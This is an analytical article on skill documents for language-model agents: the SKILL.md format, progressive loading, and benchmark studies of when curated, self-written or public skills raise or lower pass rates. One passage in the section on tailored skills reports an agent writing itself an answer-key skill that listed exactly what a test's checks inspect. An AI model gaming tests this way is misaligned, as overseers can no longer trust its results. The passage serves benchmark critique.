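# Skill documents as reusable procedural memory for language-model agents, and when they help or mislead

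## What a skill document is and how an agent uses one

A skill document is a written procedure that tells a language-model agent how to do one kind of task, such as filling in a PDF form or reviewing a code change. The agent reads it when a task of that kind comes up. People write skill documents to pass on what they know about a job, and agents also write them from records of their own earlier work. Since late 2025, a common file format has spread across competing products, and public collections now hold millions of these files. Researchers have only recently begun to test, with controlled experiments, whether skill documents make agents more reliable.

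### Agents that start afresh

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that works on a task in steps: it calls a tool, such as one that opens a file or runs a command, sees the result, and picks the next step. A program around the model, called the harness, makes this possible. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the harness as the program that connects the model to its surroundings by offering tools, managing files, running scripts and returning results. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses.

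At each step, the model can work only with what it learned in training and what is in its context window, the text it can take in at once. This includes the harness's standing instructions, the user's request, the files the agent has opened and every tool result so far. The window holds a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words), so anything added to it takes up room that the task may need.

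An agent usually loses the contents of its context window when a task ends. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the normal design as an agent that receives a task, reasons, calls tools, answers and resets, losing whatever it found out. Ordinary use does not change the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, so the model doesn't retain anything that way either. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent skills, gives the example of a coding agent that has fixed the same type of bug a hundred times and treats the next one as new. This slightly overstates the loss, because the model knows a good deal about common bugs from training. The agent mainly loses local knowledge. If it needed twenty minutes to discover that a project's tests fail unless a database is running, it will need those twenty minutes again tomorrow, and will probably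 make the same wrong guesses.

### Knowing how, and the forms it takes

The obvious remedy is to write notes and give them to the agent next time. These notes can hold different kinds of knowledge, which psychologists classify by type of memory. Semantic memory holds facts, such as the test database being called "staging". Episodic memory holds records of events, such as the tests failing last Tuesday because nobody had started the database. Procedural memory holds knowledge of how to do something, such as starting the database and waiting for it to respond before running the tests. Jiang and colleagues take the distinction from ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking in which procedural memory consists of rules that pair a condition with an action.

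Most skills combine workflow instructions with background knowledge, since a procedure for a real job nearly always needs some facts to go with it. In *How Agent Skills Evolve*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied 84,200 skills from GitHub and found workflow instructions in 98.2% of them and background knowledge in 97.8%.

Jiang and colleagues formally define a skill as S = (C, π, T, R), which helps to distinguish skills from tools and plans. C is a condition that determines whether the skill applies to the current situation and goal. The policy π maps what the agent has seen so far to its next action, and it may consist of plain instructions, program code or both. T is a test for whether the skill has finished, successfully or not. R is the interface, the name and inputs an agent uses to call the skill. Under this definition, a tool such as a web search isn't a skill because it performs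 one operation and makes no decisions. A plan isn't a skill either, because an agent makes it for one session and then discards it.

Written procedural memory comes in several forms. *TalentRL* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the systems that introduced them. Reflexion keeps an agent's verbal feedback on its own attempts. ExpeL draws general insights from many trajectories (full records of individual attempts), and Agent Workflow Memory turns trajectories into routines. The table compares these with the files that developers now keep for their agents, though individual systems differ from it in details.

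| Form | Who writes it | When it enters the context window | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection on a failure | The agent, after a failed attempt | At the next attempt at the same task | Usually until the agent finishes or gives up that task |
| List of lessons, or playbook | The agent or a helper model, from many attempts | At the start of later tasks, whole or in part | Across tasks, with additions and edits |
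| Workflow | A model, from trajectories | At the start of later tasks of a similar kind | Across tasks, close to the runs it came from |
| Repository instruction file (AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md) | Developers, sometimes with an agent's help | At the start of every session on a code project | As long as the file stays in the project |
| Skill (SKILL.md) | People, agents or both | When a task matches its description | Until someone changes or deletes it; it can move between projects and harnesses |

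Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, stores its skills as programs to run, whereas the forms in the table are mostly text for a model to read and interpret.

A skill differs from a repository instruction file such as CLAUDE.md mainly in when it is loaded. CLAUDE.md takes up context in every session, even when it isn't needed, while the body of a skill does so only in sessions that use it. Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, *Extend Claude with skills*, advises developers to make a skill when they keep pasting the same checklist into the chat, or when a section of CLAUDE.md has grown from a fact into a procedure.

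### Inside a SKILL.md file

A skill is a folder. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the public definition of the format, requires just one file in it, SKILL.md, and that file opens with two labelled fields. The name may have up to 64 characters and must match the name of the folder. The description, of up to 1,024 characters, should cover both what the skill does and when to use it. Below these fields the author may write anything at all. The folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and assets such as templates. Here is an invented example:

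```
---
name: expense-report
description: Builds a monthly expense report from receipts. Use when
  the user uploads receipts or asks about expenses or reimbursement.
---
1. Run scripts/extract.py on each receipt to get date, amount, currency.
2. Convert foreign amounts at the rate for the date on the receipt.
3. If a receipt has no readable date, ask the user. Do not guess.
4. For meals and hotels, read references/limits.md and flag any excess.
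5. Check that the lines add up to the total, then save report.xlsx.
```

In this example, the description serves as the condition C from the formal definition, the numbered steps are the policy π, and the name is most of the interface R. The format has no field for T, the test of whether the job is done, so an author who wants the agent to check its work has to write the check into the steps, as in step 5. Huang and colleagues found steps for verifying results in 35.2% of skills and instructions for recovering from a failure in 49.6%.

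Real skills tend to be longer and plainer than this one. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a median body length of 687 words across 138,133 public SKILL.md files. Only 14.6% of the skills Huang and colleagues studied came with scripts, so the typical skill is a page or two of prose, and its effect depends on how the model interprets it.

### From the description to the finished task

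An agent may have dozens of skills installed, and loading the full text of all of them would leave too little room for the task. The format therefore has the harness load them in stages, which is called progressive disclosure. The Agent Skills website calls the stages discovery, activation and execution.

At discovery, when a session starts, the harness puts only the name and description of each skill into the context window. This takes about 100 tokens per skill, so fifty skills use about 5,000. The specification recommends keeping a skill's body under 5,000 tokens, and loading fifty bodies at that limit would use 250,000.

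Suppose a user uploads fourteen receipts and writes, "Can you do my March expenses?" The model compares the request with the skill descriptions in its window. If it picks the expense skill, it activates the skill by opening SKILL.md, which adds the five steps to the window. During execution, the agent runs the script on each receipt and opens the file of spending limits only if it comes across a meal or a hotel. Anthropic describes the same sequence for a PDF skill in its launch post for the format, *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, and points out that the agent can run a script without loading its code into the window, since only the output has to go there.

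Things can go wrong at every point, and the faults need different repairs.

*The agent does not find the skill.* At discovery, the agent has only the description to go by. The specification gives "Helps with PDFs" as an example of a poor description, because it doesn't say what the skill does with PDFs or when to use it. Zhang and colleagues ran automatic checks on their collection and found that 52.3% of the skills lacked guidance on when to use them. Huang and colleagues found that 28.9% did. The difference in methods explains at least part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues matched text patterns in every public file they could gather. Huang and colleagues took only skills with more than three recorded changes and had a language model label their parts, and skills that people keep revising are likely to be better than most.

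How much a faulty description hurts skill selection is less clear. Zhang and colleagues built a keyword search over the descriptions of 20,000 skills and checked whether a query made from a skill's metadata ranked that skill first. The search ranked the right skill first for 88.5% of skills with sound descriptions and 82.6% of those with faulty ones. With harder queries, made only from a skill's name and file path, the figures were 26.7% and 24.3%. These differences are modest, and they may not carry over to a harness such as Claude Code, where a model chooses among the descriptions instead of running a keyword search. Zhang and colleagues treat their result as a lower bound on the damage, but they also allow that a selector working by meaning might narrow the gap, in which case the result would not be a lower bound.

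An agent may not load a skill even when it can see the right description. Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues (2026) stress in *GitSkills* that this choice is probabilistic and that no compiler or other automatic check enforces it, as one would for ordinary software. Given the same request, the agent can open the skill in one session and ignore it in the next. Skill authors respond by rewording. In the histories that Huang and colleagues examined, 9.38% of the labelled changes aimed to make a skill easier to retrieve. For instance, one author added words about visualization to a design skill so that requests for charts would trigger it. Broader wording risks making the agent load the skill for tasks it was never meant for.

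*The agent does not follow it.* An agent can read all five steps and skip the last one. Destefanis and colleagues note that unclear instructions can lead to incomplete or incorrect work with no error message. The user then receives a spreadsheet that looks finished, but nobody has checked its total. Li and colleagues recorded whether agents opened the skills supplied with each task, and found that many of the remaining failures came after the agent had opened them. Scripts help because a program performs its steps the same way each time.

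*The skill is wrong.* If the company's rule is to convert currencies at the month-end rate, step 2 of the example puts an error into every report with a foreign receipt, and an agent that follows instructions well will make the error more consistently than one that doesn't. Ding and colleagues describe a related case, in which an agent derives a procedure from one successful run and later reuses it in a situation it no longer fits. Such errors are hard to count. Zhang and colleagues report at least one defect in 91.8% of public skills, but some of the defects they list are trivial (44.3% of skills repeat their own name as a heading), and none of their 31 checks can determine whether a procedure leads to the right result. That requires running the skill on a task and checking the outcome.

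A skill can go out of date when tools, file formats or company rules change and its text stays the same. Of the skills that Huang and colleagues collected, 64.3% had at least two valid commits (recorded changes, including the one that creates the file), so roughly a third had seen no real revision since their creation. Even among the skills with more than three commits, 58.5% had undergone fewer than five later changes. Of all revisions, 83.1% came within a week of the previous one, which fits a pattern of early repairs and then no further changes. The unrevised skills aren't necessarily out of date, since the data cover less than eight months and some procedures don't need changing. Developers mostly reuse skills by copying the folder, Destefanis and colleagues explain. This makes upkeep harder because a correction to the original does not automatically reach the copies. Claude Code now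 includes a command that has the agent audit its own instruction files and skills for outdated or conflicting content.

### The spread of the format

Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and published it as an open standard in December. On 22 October 2026 the company gave the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that Anthropic had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Anthropic's announcement, *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), reports 1 million published skills, nearly 280 million installations, and support from more than 70 agent platforms, including ChatGPT, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The foundation also hosts AGENTS.md, the format for repository instruction files.

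*Agent Skills*, by the foundation's vice president, Jones, shows that the counts of skills and installations come from a single registry, skills.sh. A search of GitHub gives a larger number. Destefanis and colleagues found 3,797,117 SKILL.md files in 282,200 public repositories in July 2026. About half were exact copies of another file, which leaves 1,877,981 distinct texts. Companies also have private skills, which nobody has counted. Installing a skill only puts a folder where an agent can find it. The agent may never open the file, and if it does, the file may not help.

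### Measuring whether a skill helps

An agent's pass rate is the share of its attempts that meet the task's checks. If an agent with a skill installed has a pass rate of 60%, the skill may not be the reason, because the model may be strong, the harness may be good, or the tasks may be easy. Paired evaluation estimates the skill's effect by running the same agent on the same tasks with the skill available and without it, then comparing the results. Li and colleagues give every run a fresh, identical computing environment and use an automatic test to decide whether it passes. Because a language model can succeed once and fail the next time, they run each task three times under each condition, average the results within each task, and then average across tasks.

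The simplest summary is the difference between the two pass rates in percentage points. Li and colleagues also report the normalized gain, a measure they take from a 1998 paper by Hake:

g = (pass rate with skill − pass rate without) / (1 − pass rate without)

The denominator is the share of attempts that fail without the skill. One of the agents tested, Codex running OpenAI's model GPT-5.5, passed 46.8% of attempts without skills and 66.5% with them, a gain of 19.7 percentage points. Without skills, 53.2% of attempts failed, so the skills closed 19.7 / 53.2, or 37%, of the gap to a perfect score.

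The two measures can rank the same skills differently. A rise of 10 points from a start of 20% gives a normalized gain of 12.5%, and the same rise from 80% gives 50%. This seems fair if the last failures are the hardest to remove, which is an assumption about the tasks. Harmful skills give odd results, since a ten-point fall from 90% gives −100% and the same fall from 20% gives −12.5%. The average gain also depends on the order of calculation. If one agent goes from 0% to 20% and another from 80% to 100%, their gains are 20% and 100%, with a mean of 60%, but the gain calculated from their average pass rates (40% and 60%) is only 33%. Li and colleagues calculate each agent's gain first and then take the mean.

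This type of paired comparison measures the effect of making a skill available, which can differ from the effect of reading it. If an agent opens a skill in half of its runs, and the skill adds 20 points in those runs and nothing in the others, the measured difference is 10 points. Someone deciding whether to install the skill needs that 10-point figure. An author who wants to improve the skill also needs to know how often the agent opened the file, because the difference may be small either because the agent ignored the skill's description or because the procedure didn't help. The average can also hide losses. If a skill turns three failures into successes and one success into a failure across ten tasks, the score rises by 20 points, and the new failure is visible only in the results for each task.

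## SkillsBench: expert-written skills on 87 tasks

The worked example above comes from SkillsBench, a benchmark that Li and colleagues built to measure how much agents gain from curated skills, which are skills written or selected by people who know the field. The first version, from February 2026, has results for 84 tasks and seven combinations of model and harness. The revised version, from later that year, covers 87 tasks and 18 combinations. The average gain rose only slightly, from 16.2 to 16.6 percentage points. The main dispute is over how far that number applies to skills outside the benchmark.

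### How a task is built

Each task gives the agent written instructions for a piece of professional work. One asks it to analyse the activities of hedge funds from 13F filings, the quarterly reports of holdings that large investors send to the US securities regulator. The agent works in a container, an isolated computing environment that holds the task's data files. Li and colleagues withhold from the agent a reference solution, which proves that the task can be done, and a set of automatic checks, which run on the agent's output after it finishes.

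In runs with skills, the container also holds a skills folder. For the hedge fund task, the skill covers where to find the filings, how they are laid out and how to compare quarters. The instruction never mentions the skills, so the agent has to choose them by their descriptions, as it would in ordinary use. No agent completed the hedge fund task without skills, and 68.5% of attempts passed with them.

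An attempt can fail because of a single test. On a task about an earthquake, one agent found the right event, location and magnitude but used the wrong coordinates for the nearest plate boundary, so it calculated a distance of 3,562 km instead of 3,878 km. The output passed seven of the eight tests, and the attempt failed. Most of the tasks are also long. A human specialist would need between one and four hours for 53 of them, and longer for another 28.

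Contributors submitted 400 tasks, and Li and colleagues accepted 87. Their rules are meant to keep answers out of the skills. A skill must give guidance for a class of problems and may not contain the task's file names, constants, expected outputs or the exact commands that solve it. An automated agent searches each submission for such leaks before a human reviewer reads it. Contributors are also supposed to write their skills independently of the benchmark, from public repositories or their own experience.

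Reviewers also reject tasks that agents can solve without procedural guidance and tasks on which the skills make no measurable difference. This is sensible in a benchmark meant to compare how well agents use skills, but it means the average gain comes from tasks chosen partly because skills help with them. Someone who installs a skill for an arbitrary job should expect a smaller gain.

### The average gain and how it is spread

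The pass rate averaged 33.9% without skills and 50.5% with them across the 18 combinations. About 5% of runs earned partial credit, so the share of runs that fully solved the task was slightly lower, at 31.3% and 47.7%.

Every combination gained from skills, but by very different amounts. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model, rose only 4.1 points, from 16.0% to 20.1%. GLM 5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, rose 25.7 points, from 32.7% to 58.4%. Both ran in OpenHands, an open-source harness. A model's score without skills is a poor predictor of its gain. In the same harness, GPT-5.5 started from 51.5% and gained 15.8 points, while Claude Opus 4.8 started from 45.7% and gained 8.4. A weaker model with skills can score higher than a stronger one without them. MiniMax M2.7 reached 34.9% with skills, just above GLM 5.1's 32.7% without them.

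On average, the agents were no slower with the skills. For Claude Opus 4.7 in OpenHands, time per task fell from 10.0 minutes to 6.5 and cost per attempt from $10.99 to $6.37, presumably because it spent less effort looking for a method. Gemini 3.1 Pro in the same harness, however, used more than twice as many tokens with the skills as without them.

The ten tasks that benefited most account for nearly half of the average gain, 7.7 of the 16.6 points. Their pass rate rose by 67 points on average, compared with about 10 points for the other 77 tasks.

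Results for newer models look similar. The SkillsBench leaderboard from Vals AI, a testing company, had 36 entries as of its 19 November 2026 update. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has the highest score with skills, at 69.8%, followed by Grok 4.5 at 66.0% and Gemini 3.7 Flash at 65.9%. In a chart of gains for ten of the models, skills raised scores by 17.6 to 25.4 points. Gemini 3.7 Flash gained 21.0 points, from about 45% without skills, so better training has not made the skills redundant for at least this newer model.

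Scores from different testers are not interchangeable. With skills, GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 62.6% in Vals AI's tests and 66.5% in the revised paper. The rules for counting runs also differ. BenchFlow, which maintains the tasks, bases the official scores for its public release, *SkillsBench v1.1*, on runs that did not time out. Li and colleagues count a timeout as a failure if they have no complete run to replace it.

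### The same model in two harnesses

Li and colleagues ran each of three models in both OpenHands and its developer's own harness. The last column gives the share of runs with skills available in which the agent opened at least one skill.

| Model | Harness | Without skills | With skills | Gain (points) | Opened a skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | 19.7 | 99.2% |
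| GPT-5.5 | OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.8 | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenHands | 33.8% | 52.8% | 19.0 | 54.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | 18.2 | 68.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% | 11.1 | 74.3% |

All three models gained more from skills in their developer's harness than in OpenHands, by between 4 and 7 points. Gemini probably gained less in OpenHands because it often didn't open the skills there. It passed 68.7% of the runs in which it opened a skill and, by subtraction, about 34% of the runs in which it opened none, which is almost exactly its score without skills. The agent may open skills more readily on some kinds of task, which could skew this comparison, but the result is consistent with unread skills having no effect.

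That explanation fails for Claude Opus 4.7, which opened skills more often in OpenHands but gained less there. How the harness presents a skill, or how it runs the steps that follow, must also matter. Li and colleagues list discovery, prompting, execution and tool handling as possible causes, but do not separate their effects.

### Differences between fields

| Field | Gain (points) | Without skills | With skills | Tasks |
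|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 14 |
| Media and content production | 24.1 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 14 |
| Software engineering | 11.6 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 8 |

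Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most with procedures the model saw few examples of in training, such as processing scientific signals, and less in software and mathematics, which training data covers well. This is plausible, but the figures support it only weakly because single tasks move them so much. The whole gain in cybersecurity comes from two tasks, detecting intrusions and auditing software dependencies, which rose by 81.5 and 59.3 points. The other five tasks lost almost 2 points on average. Half of the gain in software engineering comes from one task, about replaying a language model's cache.

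The first version of SkillsBench reported a gain of 51.9 points in healthcare, from 34.2% to 86.1%. The EvalEval newsletter's *SkillsBench Review*, a critique of that version, notes that the healthcare category had only two tasks, one on converting laboratory units and one on protein expression. Manufacturing, with a gain of 41.9 points, had three. The revised paper has no healthcare category and puts both tasks under natural science. It also says its figures for cybersecurity and media should be treated as descriptive, since each field has fewer than eight tasks.

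A program decides whether each SkillsBench attempt passes, so the benchmark can't include tasks such as judging whether a non-compete clause is enforceable. *SkillsBench Review* argues that skills might be most valuable for this kind of work, but SkillsBench can't test that claim.

### How many skills, and how long

In both versions of the paper, Li and colleagues also group the results by how many skills came with each task and how much text the skills contained.

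| Skills supplied with the task | Gain, first version | Gain, revised version |
|---|---|---|
| One | 17.8 | 18.0 |
| Two or three | 18.6 | 19.0 |
| Four or more | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| Compact text | 17.1 | 19.0 |
| Standard text | 10.1 | 21.5 |
| Detailed text | 18.8 | 14.5 |
| Comprehensive text | −2.9 | 0.7 |

In the revised version, tasks with at most three skills gained almost twice as much as tasks with four or more, and the difference was larger in the first version. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that extra material hinders the agent or gives it conflicting guidance, and they advise skill writers to keep skills focused.

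The advice may well be right, but these numbers can't establish it, because they compare different tasks rather than the same task with different numbers of skills. A task that needs five skills probably differs in other ways from one that needs one. The results for length are even less reliable. Standard-length skills gave the smallest gain of the three shorter groups in the first version and the largest in the revised one. Only the poor result for comprehensive skills appeared in both versions, and in the revised version it is based on five tasks.

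The experimental settings may also explain this result. Li and colleagues list a sliding window of 8,000 tokens, which drops the oldest turns when it fills up. If this limit applied to the runs with long skills, part of a skill could have left the window before the agent needed it. The result would then be of little use for agents with larger windows. Comparing a long and a short version of the same skill on the same task would be far more informative.

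### Tasks on which skills lowered the score

On 13 of the 87 tasks, the average pass rate was lower with skills than without. Li and colleagues compared trajectories with and without skills on these tasks and described three ways a procedure that looks sound can do harm.

*The procedure takes too much work.* On a task about adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead, the score fell by 5.6 points. The skill steered agents towards a more rigorous but more laborious optimization method, instead of a simpler one that would have given a valid answer.

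A skill can lower scores by replacing a better approach. On a task about putting blocks of exams in order, agents scored 7.4 points lower with the skill. Without it, a model would often write and debug a direct solution, but the skill's generic procedure took its place.

*The skill requires something the agent can't repair.* Skills in this group commit the agent to a fragile framework or file format. When something breaks, the agent has more to debug and may fail before producing a correct file. Performance also fell by 7.4 points on a task involving Suricata, a program that watches network traffic for intrusions.

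Li and colleagues attribute all these cases to skills that describe one correct method without giving its limits or a less demanding alternative. They propose that the header of a SKILL.md file should state the resources the procedure is expected to need, the situations it suits and a simple fallback.

This advice is useful, but the evidence that these particular skills did harm is weak. Each task had 54 runs per condition (18 combinations, three runs each), so a drop of 7.4 points means four fewer runs passed, and a drop of 5.6 points means three fewer. If about half of the runs on a task pass, two independent sets of 54 runs typically differ by around 10 points by chance. Some tasks would therefore show a small loss even if no skill did harm.

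Choosing tasks for close study because their scores fell makes this problem worse, since a researcher who looks through failed runs for a reason will usually find one. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026), an audit of the benchmark's grading code, examines whether the declines could be noise. It considers regression to the mean, in which an unusually bad result tends to improve on a repeat measurement. It also considers selection bias and target leakage through shared variables, in which two quantities look related because both include the same measurement.

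The first version reported larger losses. Skills lowered scores on 16 of 84 tasks, including a fall of 39.3 points on a task about merging category trees. With seven combinations and five runs each, that fall amounts to about 14 of 35 runs, which is hard to attribute to chance. Li and colleagues suggested that the skills introduced conflicting guidance or needless complexity on tasks the models already handled well. The revised set omits that task and another that had fallen by 12.9 points. It keeps a power-grid task that had fallen by 14.3 points, but that task is no longer among the largest losses. The milder losses in the revised version therefore partly reflect the change of tasks and don't show that skills have become safer. The 39.3-point fall remains the strongest evidence in this benchmark that a curated skill can seriously harm performance.

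### Skills the agent writes for itself beforehand

If a model can already describe how to do a job, people might not need to write skills for it. To test this, both versions of SkillsBench include a condition in which the agent writes its own skills before attempting the task.

In the first version, a single prompt asked the agent to write the skills and then solve the task in the same session. *OpenSkill* (2026) reproduces the prompt, which asks for one to five short documents. Across five combinations, the average score was 1.3 points lower than without skills. Li and colleagues found that some of the documents were too vague to help. For example, they recommended pandas, a common data library, without explaining how to use it. On specialized tasks, the models often did not identify the need for specialized knowledge.

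The revised version separated writing skills from solving the task. In one session, an agent read the instruction and wrote skills using skill-creator, Anthropic's skill for writing skills, under orders not to solve the task. In a second session, a fresh agent attempted the task with only those skills available, and the results were worse.

| Model and harness | Without skills | Self-generated skills | Curated skills |
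|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The losses are 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 points. Li and colleagues examined a few trajectories, chosen because their results differed sharply between conditions, and found three causes.

In 10 of 12 trajectories from Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent did not list, read or mention the skills.

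In Claude Code, both sessions ran one after the other within a single trial, so writing the skills could also use up the attempt. On a 3D model conversion task, the agent writing the skill had already produced a correct file, but saved it only to a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task. The trial ended while the agent was still writing the skill.

When an agent did use its self-generated skills, it could inherit their mistakes. One task is to find the mass of a scanned object. The self-generated skill stated that the coordinates were in millimetres and included a script that applied the conversion. Two agents ran the script without questioning it and got a mass wrong by a factor of a thousand, though every other step was correct. The curated skill for the same task warns against assuming millimetres. Ten days after the runs, the maintainers changed the checks to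 accept the millimetre reading as well, which makes the example less clear.

These causes don't fully account for the losses. An unread skill explains why the agent gained nothing, but it shouldn't lower GPT-5.5's score in Codex by 11 points. Missing runs could explain about 1 point of that loss and about 3 points of Gemini's. Much of the remaining loss in those two harnesses has no established cause. Li and colleagues say that the deficit reflects both the quality of the skills and problems with discovery and interference between the two sessions. The result suggests that asking a model to write down a procedure in advance does not reproduce the benefit of a curated skill, but it is poor evidence that self-written skills make agents 8 to 11 points worse in general.

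Other studies also found little benefit from self-generated skills. *OpenSkill* also tried a more elaborate five-step prompt, with one step for the agent to check its skills against the instruction. Its agents passed 30.7% of attempts, about the same as without skills. *FinSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment tasks, found that self-generated skills were usually not enough to improve a single attempt. Its agents had to write the skill, reload it and solve the task within 12 turns, so writing the skill left fewer turns for the task, and nobody tested the skill.

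*MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) reports the opposite. Its agent scored 74.9% without skills, 81.2% with human-written skills and 85.2% with skills it had created itself. These scores cover only the 47 tasks for which it had created skills. The system also evaluates and manages its skills, so the difference may come from testing a skill before relying on it. Skills that an agent distils from completed runs are a separate case, because they can contain things the model did not know at the start.

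### Do the skills fit their tasks too closely?

Despite the strict rules on leaks, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* that the benchmark's skills were written to fit individual tasks. They cite a task that asks the agent to find days of flooding at US Geological Survey measuring stations. Of its three skills, one shows how to download water levels from the Survey's data service, another gives the exact web address of the flood thresholds, and the third contains code for counting the days on which the water exceeded them. None of the skills contains the answer, but an agent that follows them in order has very little left to work out.

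Li and colleagues report that scores on a flood task in the benchmark rose from 1.9% to 68.5% with skills. They say the skill supplies the standard statistical method for estimating how often floods occur. This differs from the other paper's description, so the two papers may cover different versions of the task. In both descriptions, the skill supplies the part that agents could not find themselves.

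*SkillsBench Review* gives a plainer example from the hedge fund task. The skill includes a script for comparing holdings between the second and third quarters of 2025, the same quarters the task covers. The first version's rules already banned values taken from the task, so the automatic search and the human review both missed a breach. The reviewers also found that the task's author had submitted every skill file they examined, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement that skills be independent of the benchmark.

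The benchmark's safeguards do rule out the crudest form of cheating, a skill that serves as an answer key. For a task about a web page whose layout shifts, the agent wrote such a skill for itself inside the test environment. The skill named the faulty components and listed every element that the checks would inspect, and attempts using it passed. Attempts using the curated skill, which gave only general guidance and measuring tools, failed. At least on this task, the safeguards kept the answers out of the curated skill.

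A search for forbidden strings can detect a copied file name, but not a skill whose writer knew the task and chose to explain exactly what it requires. Li and colleagues' analysis of the ten largest gains adds to the worry that skills were tailored this way, because the skills behind those gains tend to name the right data source, state the file format that the checks inspect and explain the property they test. Some of this is real expertise, since a professional would also know where the data are and what form a report should take. But if the checks enforce a requirement that the instruction leaves out, a skill can raise the score just by revealing it. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* warns that hidden grading rules of this kind undermine a task's validity.

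Li and colleagues also did not compare the skills with the same amount of irrelevant text, or with plain reference documents on the same subject. They acknowledge that some of the gain could come from having more context of any kind. The largest gains are probably too big to be explained by irrelevant text, but a bare list of facts (the web address, the file format, the unit of measurement) might provide much of the benefit of the full procedure.

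A close fit between skill and task can be realistic. A company that prepares the same report every month has good reason to write a skill for exactly that report, and the benchmark's gains are a fair guide for such a user. But the skill has to work again next month. A script tied to two particular quarters would need changing for the next filing, and SkillsBench would not detect this problem because it tests each set of skills only on the task it came with.

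The 16.6-point gain is probably optimistic for skills written without the task in mind. Li and colleagues call their own setting optimistic because the benchmark's skills average 10.1 on their 12-point quality scale, while public skills average 6.2. When Liu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 search a large public collection that did not include the curated skills, it gained only 3 points on these tasks. *SkillsBench Review* proposes a more direct test, in which one person writes the task and another writes the skill from a general description of the work. If most of the gain remained, the objection that the skills were tailored to the tasks would be much weaker. Neither version of SkillsBench separates these roles.

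## Skills taken from public collections

Developers often install skills that strangers wrote for other projects. *From Anatomy to Smells* (Hong, 2026) reports a substantial gap between the recommended way to write SKILL.md files and what people write. Two experiments tested how much public skills help. One gave agents a public skill on the right subject for each task, and the other made them search a collection of 34,198 skills.

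### A matching skill for every coding task

*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) built its tasks from public software-engineering skills. Each skill was paired with a real GitHub repository, fixed at a single commit so that every run starts from the same code. A language model then read the skill and wrote requirement documents for work on that repository. It was instructed to stay within the skill's subject but not to pass on the skill's methods. A model also wrote at least ten tests from each document's acceptance criteria, and these had to run the agent's code instead of searching it for keywords.

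The first version of *SWE-Skills-Bench*, from March 2026, covered 49 skills and about 565 tasks. A revision in October doubled the number of skills to 98 and gave each ten tasks. Han and colleagues ran each of these 980 tasks in four combinations of model and harness, once with the skill and once without, for a total of 3,920 pairs of runs. They score a run by its pass ratio, the share of the tests it passes, so an agent earns partial credit for work that SkillsBench would usually count as a failure.

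With the skills, the average pass ratio rose from 76.6% to 76.9%. Four skills helped significantly, two did significant harm, and the other 92 had no statistically significant effect. The March results were similar, with an average gain of 1.2% and no improvement from 39 of the 49 skills. In March, the effect on token use ranged from a modest saving to a 451% increase, while pass rates stayed the same.

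The counts of helpful and harmful skills depend on a statistical test. Han and colleagues average the change on each task over the four combinations, which gives ten numbers per skill. If a skill had no effect, each number would be as likely to be negative as positive. The test therefore flips the signs in every possible way (1,024 for ten numbers) and counts how often the average is at least as extreme as the real one. If that happens less than 5% of the time, the skill is labeled helpful or harmful. At that threshold, the test would label about five of the 98 skills by chance even if none had any effect. It labeled six, so some of the labels are probably false. The test probably also missed some real effects, because it used only ten tasks per skill. The 92 unlabeled skills include one that raised the average by 10.1 points and one that lowered it by 7.7.

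The gain on software tasks was larger in SkillsBench than in SWE-Skills-Bench, probably in part because of how SkillsBench's reviewers chose the tasks. In SWE-Skills-Bench, agents already passed three quarters of the tests without skills, and the requirement documents name the files to change, the edge cases and the conditions for being done. A developer's two-line request would leave more for a skill to supply. But every task in SWE-Skills-Bench falls within its skill's subject, and a developer's ordinary work would match an installed skill less closely. It is therefore hard to say whether skills would help more or less in everyday use than they did in this benchmark.

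### What helped and what did harm

The largest gain, 17.7 points, came from a skill for Viper, a Go library that reads a program's settings. In one task, the agent had to write a settings loader in which explicit overrides take precedence over environment variables, which take precedence over files. Without the skill, the agent wrote its own fragile parser and passed 26.7% of the tests. With the skill, it used Viper and passed 93.3%. Across the ten Viper tasks, all 40 runs with the skill used the library, compared with 20 of the 40 without it. The agents evidently knew about Viper, so the skill mainly made them choose it every time. The tests may exaggerate the benefit, since they ultimately derive from a Viper skill, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can favour particular implementations.

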